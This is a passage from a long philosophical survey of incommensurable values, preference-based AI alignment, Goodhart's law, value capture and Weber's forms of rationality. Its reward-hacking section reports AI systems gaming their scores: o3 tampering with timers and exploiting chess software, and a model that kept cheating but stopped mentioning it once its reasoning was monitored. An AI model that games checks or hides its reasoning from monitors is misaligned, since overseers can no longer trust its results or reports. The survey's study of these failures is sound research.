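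Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity by imagining a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before. The series starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor because Mozart is more creative. Chang assumes that one small difference in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Working back up the series one sculptor at a time, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

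Luke Elson and others have noticed that this argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but a person who keeps reasoning this way will end up calling a single grain a heap. If reasoning by small steps is unreliable for heaps, it may be unreliable for sculptors as well.

Parity matters to Chang because she thinks nobody can justify a choice between things that are truly incomparable. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that such choices can be justified. In Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity, one career is better than another if it would be unreasonable for anyone not to prefer it, and the two are on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either.

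### Sen on maximal and optimal choice

The economist Amartya Sen showed that a person can choose sensibly without a complete ranking. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) he distinguished two standards:

- An option is maximal if no other available option is better than it.
- An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option.

When the options form a complete ranking, the maximal options are also the optimal ones. But suppose the choice is between music, law, and law with the extra £1,000. Law without the extra money is not maximal, because law with it is better. Music and the better-paid legal career are both maximal, because no option is better than either, but neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. A reasonable person can reject the lower-paid legal career and choose either of the others.

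Sen illustrated this with Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between two haystacks. If the ass cannot rank the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal, and starving is worse than eating either. The ass's mistake is to wait for an optimal option. Any finite list of options contains at least one maximal option, as long as the preferences aren't circular.

Sen's standard therefore keeps much of what makes optimisation attractive, because it rules out choosing an option when a better one is available. It gives less guidance, because many options may be maximal and the standard doesn't help to choose among them. It also applies to one choice at a time. Someone who exchanges the better-paid legal career for music, and later exchanges music for the worse-paid legal career, has broken no rule at either step but has lost £1,000 a year. Coherence arguments rely on sequences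 of this kind.

### Why friendship is not for sale

Nobody minds comparing the two careers, though they differ greatly, but Raz noticed that people object to some other comparisons. Chang's *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (2001) discusses his argument using her own example, in which a billionaire offers her a million dollars to end a friendship. Most people would refuse indignantly. Yet many people take a better-paid job far away and let a friendship lapse, and nobody is indignant about that.

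Raz explains this by the symbolic meaning that acts can have. Taking cash for a friendship expresses contempt for it, while moving away for work treats it as one part of a life among others. He then asks what a friend must believe for refusing the money to express respect. A friend can't believe the friendship is worth less than the money, or exactly as much. Raz thinks a friend can't believe it is worth more either, because then it would make sense to pay for friendships, and people refuse to do that too. This leaves the belief that friendship and money are incomparable, and Raz concludes that only people who hold it are capable of friendship. In his view, someone who says that money matters more to him than friends is unable to have friends, though he is not mistaken.

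Chang doubts that someone stops being a friend by thinking that a friendship is worth more than a dollar. She also points out that many people have never considered whether friendship and money are comparable, and giving the wrong answer when asked would hardly show that they had never had any friends.

Raz's case against "worth more" is weak for another reason. People may refuse to pay for a friend because a bought friendship isn't a real one, and that gives them no reason to doubt that real friendship is worth more than money.

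In an experiment Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for a child's liver transplant and saving the money for the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the child. This supports Raz's view that people attach moral significance to weighing certain things against money. But the participants presumably disliked the delay because they thought the child obviously mattered more, which is a comparison. Chang similarly suggests that people who call friendship and money incomparable have in mind an especially emphatic way of comparing them.

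Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argued that people value things in different ways, not just in different amounts. They use a car, appreciate a painting, respect a stranger and love a friend. A driver loses nothing by replacing a worn-out car with one that works equally well, but someone who replaced a friend with an equally amusing person would have misunderstood what friends are. Anderson thinks a single measure of value leaves out these differences, which determine how it makes sense to treat each thing.

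A defender of utility functions can account for friendship by giving a low score to any outcome in which somebody swaps one friend for another. The function would then match what a good friend does, but the scores wouldn't explain why replacing a friend is worse than replacing a car. Chang objects that Anderson's argument misunderstands what comparing two goods involves. A person can judge that a friend matters more than a car without valuing the two in the same way.

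### Trade-offs that people and governments make

People exchange things like friendship and life for money indirectly all the time, whatever they say about them. Chang mentions workers who accept higher wages for jobs that expose them to carcinogens, and governments that limit what they will spend to rescue sailors from a sunken submarine. Economists use such wage differences to estimate how much people value reducing their risk of death. Anderson answers that a worker who takes a dangerous job to support a family, with few other jobs available, has not put a price on his life.

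These exchanges show that people can choose between very different goods, which Raz and Sen accept, but not that they do so by applying an exchange rate they already had. If a student decides to become a lawyer after weeks of indecision, her choice doesn't show that law was worth more to her all along, because she might just as reasonably have chosen music.

Public bodies have a stronger reason to use weights, because they make thousands of similar decisions and have to justify them. The UK's Department for Transport values preventing one road death at more than £2 million when it assesses new schemes. If it used no figure, it would still approve some schemes and reject others, and its decisions would imply figures that varied from case to case and that nobody could challenge.

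Wang describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues of how livers are allocated for transplant in the United States. Sending a liver to the sickest patient in the country makes access fairer between regions, but the longer journey can damage the organ. One possible rule ranks patients by medical urgency, minus a penalty for distance. If the penalty were one point for every 50 miles, 10 extra points of urgency would offset 500 extra miles. Bertsimas and colleagues used historical data to simulate hundreds of such policies, and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, distances travelled, and how sick the transplant recipients were. They then discarded every policy that another policy beat on at least one measure without doing worse on any other. The remaining policies form a Pareto frontier, where improving one measure makes another worse. The researchers left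 the choice among these to transplant policymakers.

So it is reasonable to demand weights in public decisions, even if the values involved are incommensurable. Once officials have chosen a penalty for distance, the rule ranks every patient. But they could not learn from the simulation which penalty was correct, and on Berlin's view they could not learn it from further research either.

### Preferences in AI alignment

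Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. One of their main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a typical version, people compare pairs of answers from a language model and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the preferred answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

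Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the thinking behind such methods "preferentist" and divide it into four claims, all of which they reject. The first is that people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences. The second is that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that AI systems should too. The third is that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and the fourth is that a system serving many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

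Their objection to the first claim draws on incommensurability. They imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where the person faces a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and yet not be indifferent between them, which they call a preferential gap. Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti found experimental evidence of such gaps. When they let people say that they could not rank two gambles for money, about 40 per cent did so at least once, though not often. When the experimenters forced them to choose, their choices became less consistent.

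Most comparisons used in training force people to choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls alignment "flawed from the start" for this reason, and adds that a perfectly rational person can look irrational when she has to state a preference she doesn't have. The usual statistical model shows how this could happen. It allows for mistakes by making better options more likely, and not certain, to win:

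$$P(\text{choose } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{\beta U(A)}}{e^{\beta U(A)} + e^{\beta U(B)}}$$

In a Boltzmann model of choice, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $\exp(\beta U)$, where $U$ is the option's utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the better option. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and people choose law over music half the time. The two careers then have equal utility in the model. If people also choose law with a pay rise over law without one 95 per cent of the time, the rise adds about 2.9 to the utility of law, so the model predicts that they will choose the better-paid legal career over music 95 per cent of the time. But if the careers are incommensurable, the true figure may still be near 50 per cent. No assignment of utilities would then fit all three results, and the model would have to treat some reasonable choices as errors.

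Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference doesn't include its reasons. Someone who prefers one research paper to another may find it more novel, more useful or just better written, and a system given only the preference can't predict which papers that person will like next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as freedom and security. The person then weighs these standards against each other where possible, which may leave some pairs of options unranked, and finally decides using the resulting ranking. Researchers could represent the unranked pairs by giving each option several scores, or a range of scores, instead of one.

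Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems should aim to meet the standards of a social role, such as that of a good assistant, with everyone affected having a say in those standards. Wang doubts that this avoids the problem, because an assistant should be both honest and kind, and the two can conflict with no correct rate for trading one off against the other. Wang also worries that working out such standards is less democratic than collecting preferences, because it relies more on experts.

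### How widespread the assumption is

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much alignment research depends on preferences. They began with four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

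Cohen's kappa, in the last column of the table, measures how much more often two readers agree than they would by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Finding | Share of papers | Readers agreed | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |

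Agreement of 75 per cent is only 7 points above chance, because two readers who each answered "no definition" at random 80 per cent of the time would agree on 68 per cent of papers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Perfect agreement would be 32 points above chance, so kappa is about 0.22 (7 ÷ 32). Kappa can understate agreement when most answers are the same, and a version that corrects for this gives 0.50, 0.71 and 0.69 for the three findings. The figure for missing definitions is still the least secure. On some other questions, such as whether a paper treats value as one thing or many, the readers agreed only about half the time. Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at around 85 per cent, but the fifteen figures they report average about 70 per cent.

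The choice of papers also limits what we can conclude from the percentages. Papers that cite the founding work on learning from human feedback are likely to use that method, which trains a model to maximise a reward. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the 87 per cent figure unsurprising. The figure describes one influential school up to 2024 rather than alignment research as a whole.

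Smart and colleagues go further, claiming that researchers who use these methods are committed to believing that human values are individual, unchanging and reducible to one scale. That doesn't follow, since an engineer can maximise a reward simply because it makes a chatbot more helpful. Engineers are committed to that belief only if they also claim that the reward captures what people value.

### Tasioulas on preference-based ethics

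In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the Oxford philosopher Tasioulas (2022) reads Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* as assuming that the right act is the one that satisfies human preferences most. He objects that this could justify feeding a few Christians to the lions if enough Romans enjoyed watching. Preferences can also come from prejudice or false information, and oppressed people may learn to want only what they can get. Ethics has to address what people *should* prefer, so it can't treat their existing preferences as final.

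Russell's book considers ignoring spiteful preferences, but somebody then has to decide which preferences to ignore, and needs a reason beyond the preferences themselves.

The objection about the lions counts against adding up preferences without limit, but not against optimisation in general. An optimiser can treat a right as a constraint, as the commuter's one-hour limit excluded the bicycle, and then maximise within it. Tasioulas's argument from incommensurability is more fundamental. He says that teaching may suit him better than surgery, but there need not be a single best profession for him, only several that are no worse than any other. These are Sen's maximal options, and a function that always returns a single winner misrepresents them.

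Tasioulas applies this to a proposal by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who want to use algorithms to reduce "noise", the unwanted variation between the decisions of different judges or employers. They treat a bail decision mainly as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. Tasioulas replies that a judge may also have to consider how serious the charge is and who depends on the accused. If there is no single best way to balance these, two judges can reach different decisions without either being wrong. He admits that accepting such differences conflicts with treating like cases alike, and doesn't claim to know how to balance the two.

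Tasioulas also thinks that people care about how a decision is made, even when there is a correct answer. A cancer patient mainly wants an accurate diagnosis and may not mind whether a doctor or a machine makes it. A defendant has reason to want a human judge even if a machine would be less biased, because a judge is a fellow citizen who can be held to account. He also argues that a good life consists in taking part in worthwhile activities, so a government that put a happiness drug in the water supply would make people feel happy without giving them good lives.

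### Machines that can recognise a hard choice

If some choices have no best option, an AI system might at least report this instead of picking one. Wang argues that the two standard ways of handling several objectives both fail to do so. A weighted sum always produces a ranking. A Pareto frontier lists the options that no other option beats on every measure, but it can include several options even when the choice between them is easy. For example, saving a life and eating a slice of cake can both be on the frontier, because the cake tastes better. The frontier also can't distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones.

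A language model can generate a statement that a choice is hard, but Wang sees this as predicting what a person would say. Wang knows of no study showing that such models can distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty.

Wang's own suggestion builds on an idea of Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury whose members each have a reasonable ranking. The AI system would contain several scoring functions with slightly different weights. It would choose an option if every function ranked it highest, and report a hard choice if they disagreed. For example, law might score 8 for income and 3 for artistic fulfilment, while music scores 3 and 8. A function that gives income 40 per cent of the weight ranks music higher, and one that gives it 60 per cent ranks law higher, so the system would report a hard choice.

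| Career | Score with 40% weight on income | Score with 60% weight on income |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Law | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Law with a small pay rise (income 8.5) | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Law with a large pay rise (income 11) | 6.2 | 7.8 |

Some of the functions rank music above law and others rank law above music. A small pay rise doesn't change that, as Raz said, but after a large one they all give the same ranking. Somebody still has to choose the range of weights, though. With this range, the choice stops being hard once the income score passes 10.5, and nothing about the two careers justifies putting the boundary there. The method replaces one arbitrary weight with two, the ends of the range. That is still an improvement if the people who set them are more confident about the range than about any single weight in it.

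In *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), a workshop draft, Chang says that AI designers make two mistakes about value. They give machines measurable proxies in place of the values themselves, and they assume that one option must always be better than, worse than or equal to another. She wants machines to work from judgements about values, such as whether an applicant is creative. She also wants them to be able to answer that two options are on a par and a person must decide, as well as being able to choose either option or toss a coin.

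Suppose a company's hiring system finds two leading applicants. One is highly productive but poor at solving problems and working with others, and the other is less productive but creative and cooperative. The system reports a hard choice, and the hiring committee discusses it. If the committee commits the company to productivity, the system raises the weight of productivity just enough to put the first applicant ahead, and uses the new weight from then on. If the committee picks the first applicant without making that commitment, the system leaves its weights unchanged. Chang insists that the commitment must be real, because people can give an option more value by committing to it. On her view, a machine that merely predicted the commitment, however accurately, would be acting on a value that did not yet exist.

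Chang accepts that such a system would be slower and could never be fully autonomous, which she thinks is right for hiring, sentencing and foster care. She also wants many small systems, each for a kind of decision in which the same values matter, instead of one large general system. She allows that the mathematics might be useful even if hard choices turn out to be cases of vagueness or ignorance rather than parity. When she presented the draft in April 2025, her collaborators were still building the first versions.

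In Chang's system, judgements depend on the order in which cases arrive. An applicant the committee would have discussed in March may lose automatically in April because the committee chose between two other people in the meantime. Chang welcomes this because she thinks people's values develop through the hard choices they happen to face. That is plausible for someone choosing between law and music, but an applicant could fairly ask why an employer judged her by different weights from those it used a month earlier.

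## Measures that stand in for what people value

Chang's hiring system weighs productivity against creativity, but a company can't tell from an application form how productive or creative someone is. It has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity such as sales figures or an interviewer's marks that stands in for the quality that matters. Any optimiser has the same difficulty, because it can only compare options that have scores.

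Proxies often work until people rely on them. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in monetary policy. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), he wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people put pressure on it to control something. Goodhart's law now refers to the general observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

### Selecting on a noisy score

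The law applies even if nobody cheats and the measure is right on average. Suppose a school gives each applicant for a teaching job a mark for a sample lesson and appoints the one with the highest mark. The applicants' true teaching quality $V$ averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The mark $S$ equals true quality plus an error $Z$, which is independent of quality, averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 10. If both follow the normal curve, the expected quality of an applicant with mark $s$ is

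$$E[V \mid S=s] = 50 + (s-50)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction here is one half, so an applicant with a mark of 70 has an expected quality of 60, and the other 10 points are luck. The more applicants the school sees, the higher the winning mark and the more luck it contains.

| Applicants | Expected winning mark | Expected quality of the winner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
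| 10 | 72 | 61 | 11 |
| 50 | 82 | 66 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 23 |

The gap doubles, but the school still gains by seeing more applicants. If it knows the formula, it can correct for luck by halving everyone's distance from the average. This doesn't change the ranking, so the school appoints the same person but expects less of them.

Rare but very large errors can make stronger selection harmful. Suppose a clerical mistake also gives one applicant in 1,000 an extra 100 points. With 50 applicants, the winner's expected quality is still about 65. With 1,000, somebody has probably received the extra points and will win because of them, so the winner's expected quality drops to about 60.

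In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) showed mathematically that when errors are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. If the errors follow a power law, which makes enormous errors much more common, the correlation can become negative. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. This made little difference when extreme values of both were very rare, but they also constructed a case with heavy-tailed errors in which optimising too hard does harm.

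Luck is only one of four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018:

- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for luck, as at the school.
- Extremal: the link between proxy and goal breaks down at extreme values. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the very tallest often have illnesses that make it hard to play.
- Causal: raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Thick-soled shoes make players taller but no better.
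- Adversarial: other people manipulate the proxy. Applicants might rehearse one perfect lesson.

### Leaving out something that matters

A proxy can be free of error and still fail because it omits something people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a person who values several features of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of the four, and because attention and space are limited, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective because the other two are harder to measure.

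Suppose the four features start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, and none can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best overall | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Objective at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

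The system starts by using spare resources, which harms nothing. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being, which still helps for a while because revenue and engagement were scarce. After the third stage, the losses exceed the gains, but the objective keeps rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles at a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources for something in its objective. They also prove that the person can end up below any chosen level of utility if changing the world far enough in any direction eventually makes it either infeasible or worse than that level, and if at least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

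In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth objects that these conditions do not explain when proxies fail in practice. If the four features had all started at 3, the overall value would have risen from 12 to 14.1, because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. The conditions also exclude every utility function with a lowest possible value, although a proxy can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

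Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some feature that the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with this feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this condition holds, a robot that fully maximises the proxy will leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. For instance, a university department that counts publications might gain by writing more papers that each matter slightly less. But if no number of insignificant papers would be as good as its present work, maximising the count will eventually harm the department. The condition is plausible for much of what people value, though Neth's result covers only the final state, not how soon the harm begins.

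### Why institutions turn to numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter tried to explain why institutions use measures that their own staff know to be incomplete. He argued that officials turn to numbers mainly when they face distrust from outsiders. A secure elite can defend a decision by appealing to its own judgement, while officials with powerful critics need a rule that seems to leave no room for favouritism.

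One of Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of federal flood-control projects to exceed their costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies challenged the Corps's figures, and it responded with increasingly detailed and uniform rules for calculating them. French state engineers in the nineteenth century also had excellent mathematical training, but their position was more secure, and they kept more discretion over how to use their calculations.

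If Porter is right, showing that a measure is inaccurate may not persuade an institution to drop it. An official who overrules a bad measure is again relying on the personal judgement that the critics originally distrusted.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied what a ranking did to American law schools. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* combined surveys of reputation with figures such as entrance-test scores, graduate employment and spending, and gave each school a single overall score. For *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), Espeland and Sauder used more than 200 interviews with deans, other staff and students. They also observed professional meetings and analysed admissions statistics. They found that schools had changed in several ways:

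- Admissions staff gave more weight to test scores. Some schools moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking did not count at the time.
- Schools shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores.
- Careers staff spent time tracking down graduates who had not reported a job, and some schools gave their own graduates temporary work.
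- Schools sent expensive brochures to the people who filled in the reputation survey.

Interviews can't establish what the schools would have done without a ranking, and the schools had other reasons to want students with high scores. But the ranking's rules are the obvious explanation for why schools moved students to a programme the ranking didn't count.

Rankings can also become more accurate because people act on them. Many applicants used the rankings to choose a school, so a school that fell might attract weaker students the next year and then deserve its lower place. The rankings thus became a better guide to where strong students went, the opposite of what Goodhart's law would predict.

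### Value capture

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that value capture happens when people with rich or still developing values enter a setting that offers simplified versions of those values, usually as numbers, and the simplified versions come to dominate their reasoning. He is more interested in people who come to care about the number itself than in, say, a dean who despises rankings and follows them only to keep her job. His example is John and Shelley, two friends of a relative, who wore Fitbits on a holiday in Europe. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily target.

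Nguyen thinks that value capture can spoil an activity, as when someone who joined Twitter to understand other people starts wanting likes instead. People whose values are captured also let an institution do part of the work of deciding what they value. Institutions design their metrics to compare many people, so the metrics are a poor fit for any one person's life.

A critic might object that people need simple targets. Nguyen agrees that clear targets make it easier to reason and to justify decisions to others, and thinks this is why people adopt them. His criticism also doesn't cover people who use a metric as a rule of thumb and keep adjusting it in light of their fuller values. A critic might also object that everyone gets values from other people. Nguyen can reply that a family or a group of friends can adapt its values to its members, whereas people who use a step counter normally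 accept its measure as it is.

Institutions could also try to find better measures. In an interview with Yascha Mounk for Persuasion, Nguyen said that few good standardised tests were also accessible and easy to understand. If Porter is right about distrust, institutions need tests that outsiders can understand, and these may not be the best ones.

Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) begins with his own experience. He came to assume that success in philosophy meant climbing the journal rankings, as 99% Invisible's *The Score* recounts. He grew so bored with his writing that he nearly left the profession, then went back to following his curiosity. The book asks why scores make games more creative but make institutions rigid, a contrast that Publishers Weekly's *The Score* also describes. Part of the answer is that players can adopt a game's goal for an evening and then drop it, while an employee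 can't easily drop the measure that decides a promotion. Porchlight Books' *Objectivity Laundering*, an essay connected with the book, adds that because metrics look like plain facts, people can follow them without admitting they have made a choice about values.

Most of this evidence is anecdotal. Nguyen says he is guessing that John and Shelley never consciously decided that steps mattered more, and they may just have enjoyed reaching a target. To show that a metric had captured them, one would need to know what they valued before and whether they would approve of the change on reflection.

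Neth thinks that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model helps to explain why value capture is bad. The model does explain the harm to people who still care about what the metric omits, but it can't represent people who stop caring, because it assumes that people's true utility function stays the same while the robot works.

### Reward hacking

In machine learning, reward hacking means scoring well on a training or test signal without doing what the signal was meant to reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the well-known example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. An AI agent learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

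Early experiments on language models found a similar problem with reward models, which learn to predict human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to check the results. One of their methods had the language model write many answers and kept the one with the highest score. For this method, the improvement according to the large model followed roughly

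$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the improvement peaks at a distance of 5 and has disappeared by 10.

Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed, independent errors can't explain this fall. With such errors, the true score would keep rising with the proxy, as it does in the school's first table. Either the errors had a different distribution or another mechanism was involved. The models were small by present standards, and the "true" score came from another model instead of from people.

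By 2025 researchers were finding reward hacking in much more capable systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June that year that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1 per cent of attempts at a larger set of software tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for example, it sometimes tampered with the timer. The model could see how the research tasks were scored, which may explain much of the difference. Maier and colleagues cite another experiment, in which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had to beat a strong chess program. Once the models had inferred that they could not win legally, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

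Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in March 2025 that they could often catch a model cheating on programming tasks by having another model read its written reasoning. They then penalised the model during training for reasoning about cheating. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it, so its written reasoning was no longer a useful sign of cheating.

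Neth applies the same idea to tests of intelligence. AI companies often publicise scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. When a system passes one and sceptics ask for a harder test, people accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks asking for a harder test is often reasonable, because a benchmark is a proxy for intelligence and a system may pass it without having the general ability it was meant to indicate. This is a fair defence of replacing a flawed test, but a sceptic who rejects every test after a machine has passed it should say what result would count as evidence of intelligence.

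### Two arguments for limiting optimisation

Maier and colleagues go further and argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a "principled limit" on optimisation. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training never satisfies its objective perfectly, because models have limited capacity, the data are finite, and training algorithms find only approximate solutions.
2. The objective itself only approximates what the developers want.
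3. Under strong enough optimisation, such discrepancies can make further gains on the objective harmful, and nobody can calculate in advance when this will begin.
4. Powerful general-purpose systems will tend to acquire resources and resist correction, because these help with almost any goal.
5. Developers should therefore limit optimisation, by stopping training early or restricting the capacity of their models.

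The first step is true but establishes little, since a system that mislabels one photograph in a million also fails to satisfy its objective perfectly. The third relies on results from El-Mhamdi and his co-authors about heavy-tailed errors. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions, but they call the harmful case a "plausible default" because an AI system can go wrong in many ways that its objective doesn't exclude. But if nobody knows how the errors are distributed, further optimisation might just as well remain useful.

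Developers can also watch for problems without predicting when they will start. Maier and colleagues answer that a loss of control would be irreversible, so developers might notice it too late. That answer depends on the disputed fourth step. And if nobody can locate the danger point in advance, nobody can tell whether a proposed limit is below it. Their argument supports caution and close monitoring, but it doesn't show where a limit should be or that a fixed limit is necessary.

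The anthropologist Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, accepts that optimisation works well for logistics, route planning and allocating resources, but rejects three assumptions that she finds in AI research: that researchers can infer and quantify values from behaviour, that the resulting numbers capture what matters, and that precisely defined values are suitable targets. She thinks that turning a value into a target has three bad effects. The optimiser takes the most efficient route to the number, which is rarely the one that preserves the value. It keeps increasing things that people want only in the right amount, such as courage. It also fixes a definition of a good life while people are still working out what one is.

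The claim about courage is wrong as a criticism of optimisation in general, because an objective function can peak at a moderate amount. A cook can maximise the taste of a soup without adding as much salt as possible. The criticism does apply to many measures in use, such as publication counts, where every increase is scored as an improvement. Her third effect is more serious, because a precise definition of flourishing would still be a problem if people later understood flourishing differently, as Dewey thought they do. Her paper is conceptual and reports no data, so it can't show how often these effects occur.

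### Better objectives, more measures or weaker optimisation

A defender of optimisation can say that none of this counts against the theory. The school, the recommendation system and the boat all optimised the wrong measure effectively, and the theory explains what went wrong. It also suggests the remedies, which are to improve the objective, use more measures or optimise less.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Goodhart's law refutes optimisation as an account of intelligence. An agent that hacks its reward may be very good at achieving the goal its designers specified. But the remedies are useful advice for designers and institutions only if people can carry them out.

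Improving the objective is difficult because small mistakes can have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a large reward for reaching its final goal, but must then wait a long time before it can earn it again. Suppose the reward is 1,000 and each round takes 100 steps, so the agent averages 10 per step. If the designers also give it 50 for every step it spends at a useful intermediate stage, it will earn more by staying there, so it will never reach the goal.

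Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the system's objective as circumstances change. In their example, the designers could reward revenue and engagement while these are scarce, then change the objective before diversity and well-being fall too far. They prove that this improves overall value if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough between updates. Neth replies that the designers would have to know how much each feature mattered at every stage, including the ones they left out because they couldn't measure them.

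Some philosophers of measurement hope to make measures more legitimate by basing them on the values of the people they affect. *We Should Not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* rejects this compromise, arguing that even if it works politically, the people affected may be no better than the designers at measuring what the old measure left out.

Using more measures helps when their errors are independent. If two people mark each sample lesson independently and the school averages their marks, the expected quality of the highest-marked of 1,000 applicants rises from 73 to 76, and the gap between that applicant's mark and quality falls from 23 to 13. But if both markers ignore whether pupils remember anything a month later, averaging their marks won't correct the omission. Sauder and Espeland also found that business schools, which face several competing rankings, were under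 less pressure from any one of them than law schools were, though several rankings can still omit the same things.

Optimising less is sometimes clearly right. The school with occasional clerical errors does better by considering 50 applicants than 1,000, though it can only know this if it knows how common such errors are. Some AI designs, called quantilisers, similarly choose at random from the better options instead of always taking the best. Neth's version is to optimise a proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. He points out that people may not notice the decline in time, or may not know whether the optimisation caused it.

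Schmer-Galunder retells an example from the political scientist James Scott to show how long the harm from optimising a measure can take to appear. German foresters in the eighteenth century cleared the undergrowth and planted timber trees in regular rows. Output and revenue rose, and other countries copied the method. But the soil deteriorated and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease, and people noticed only after several generations.

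Value capture makes it even harder to stop pursuing a measure, because stopping requires someone to care about what the measure leaves out. When Nguyen thought that success in philosophy meant climbing the journal rankings, a higher place would have looked to him like an improvement.

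## Treating people and institutions as things to optimise

When law schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores to improve their place in a magazine's ranking, the students who lost out had no say in how the magazine calculated it. Commuters who rely on an unprofitable bus route may likewise have no say when the company drops it. This complaint would remain even if the measure were accurate, because it is about how people treat one another when they optimise. Sociologists and philosophers have been making versions of it for about a century.

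### Weber on formal and substantive rationality

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished two ways an economy can be rational. It is formally rational to the extent that people can and do calculate in numbers, ideally sums of money. It is substantively rational to the extent that it provides for groups of people in line with some ultimate value, such as equality or national strength. Suppose a bus company's accounts show that it would earn £40,000 more a year by dropping its route to a village. Dropping the route is formally rational, but if the villagers can then no longer reach the hospital, an egalitarian will call the decision substantively irrational. The accounts cannot settle this, since they record only what passengers pay.

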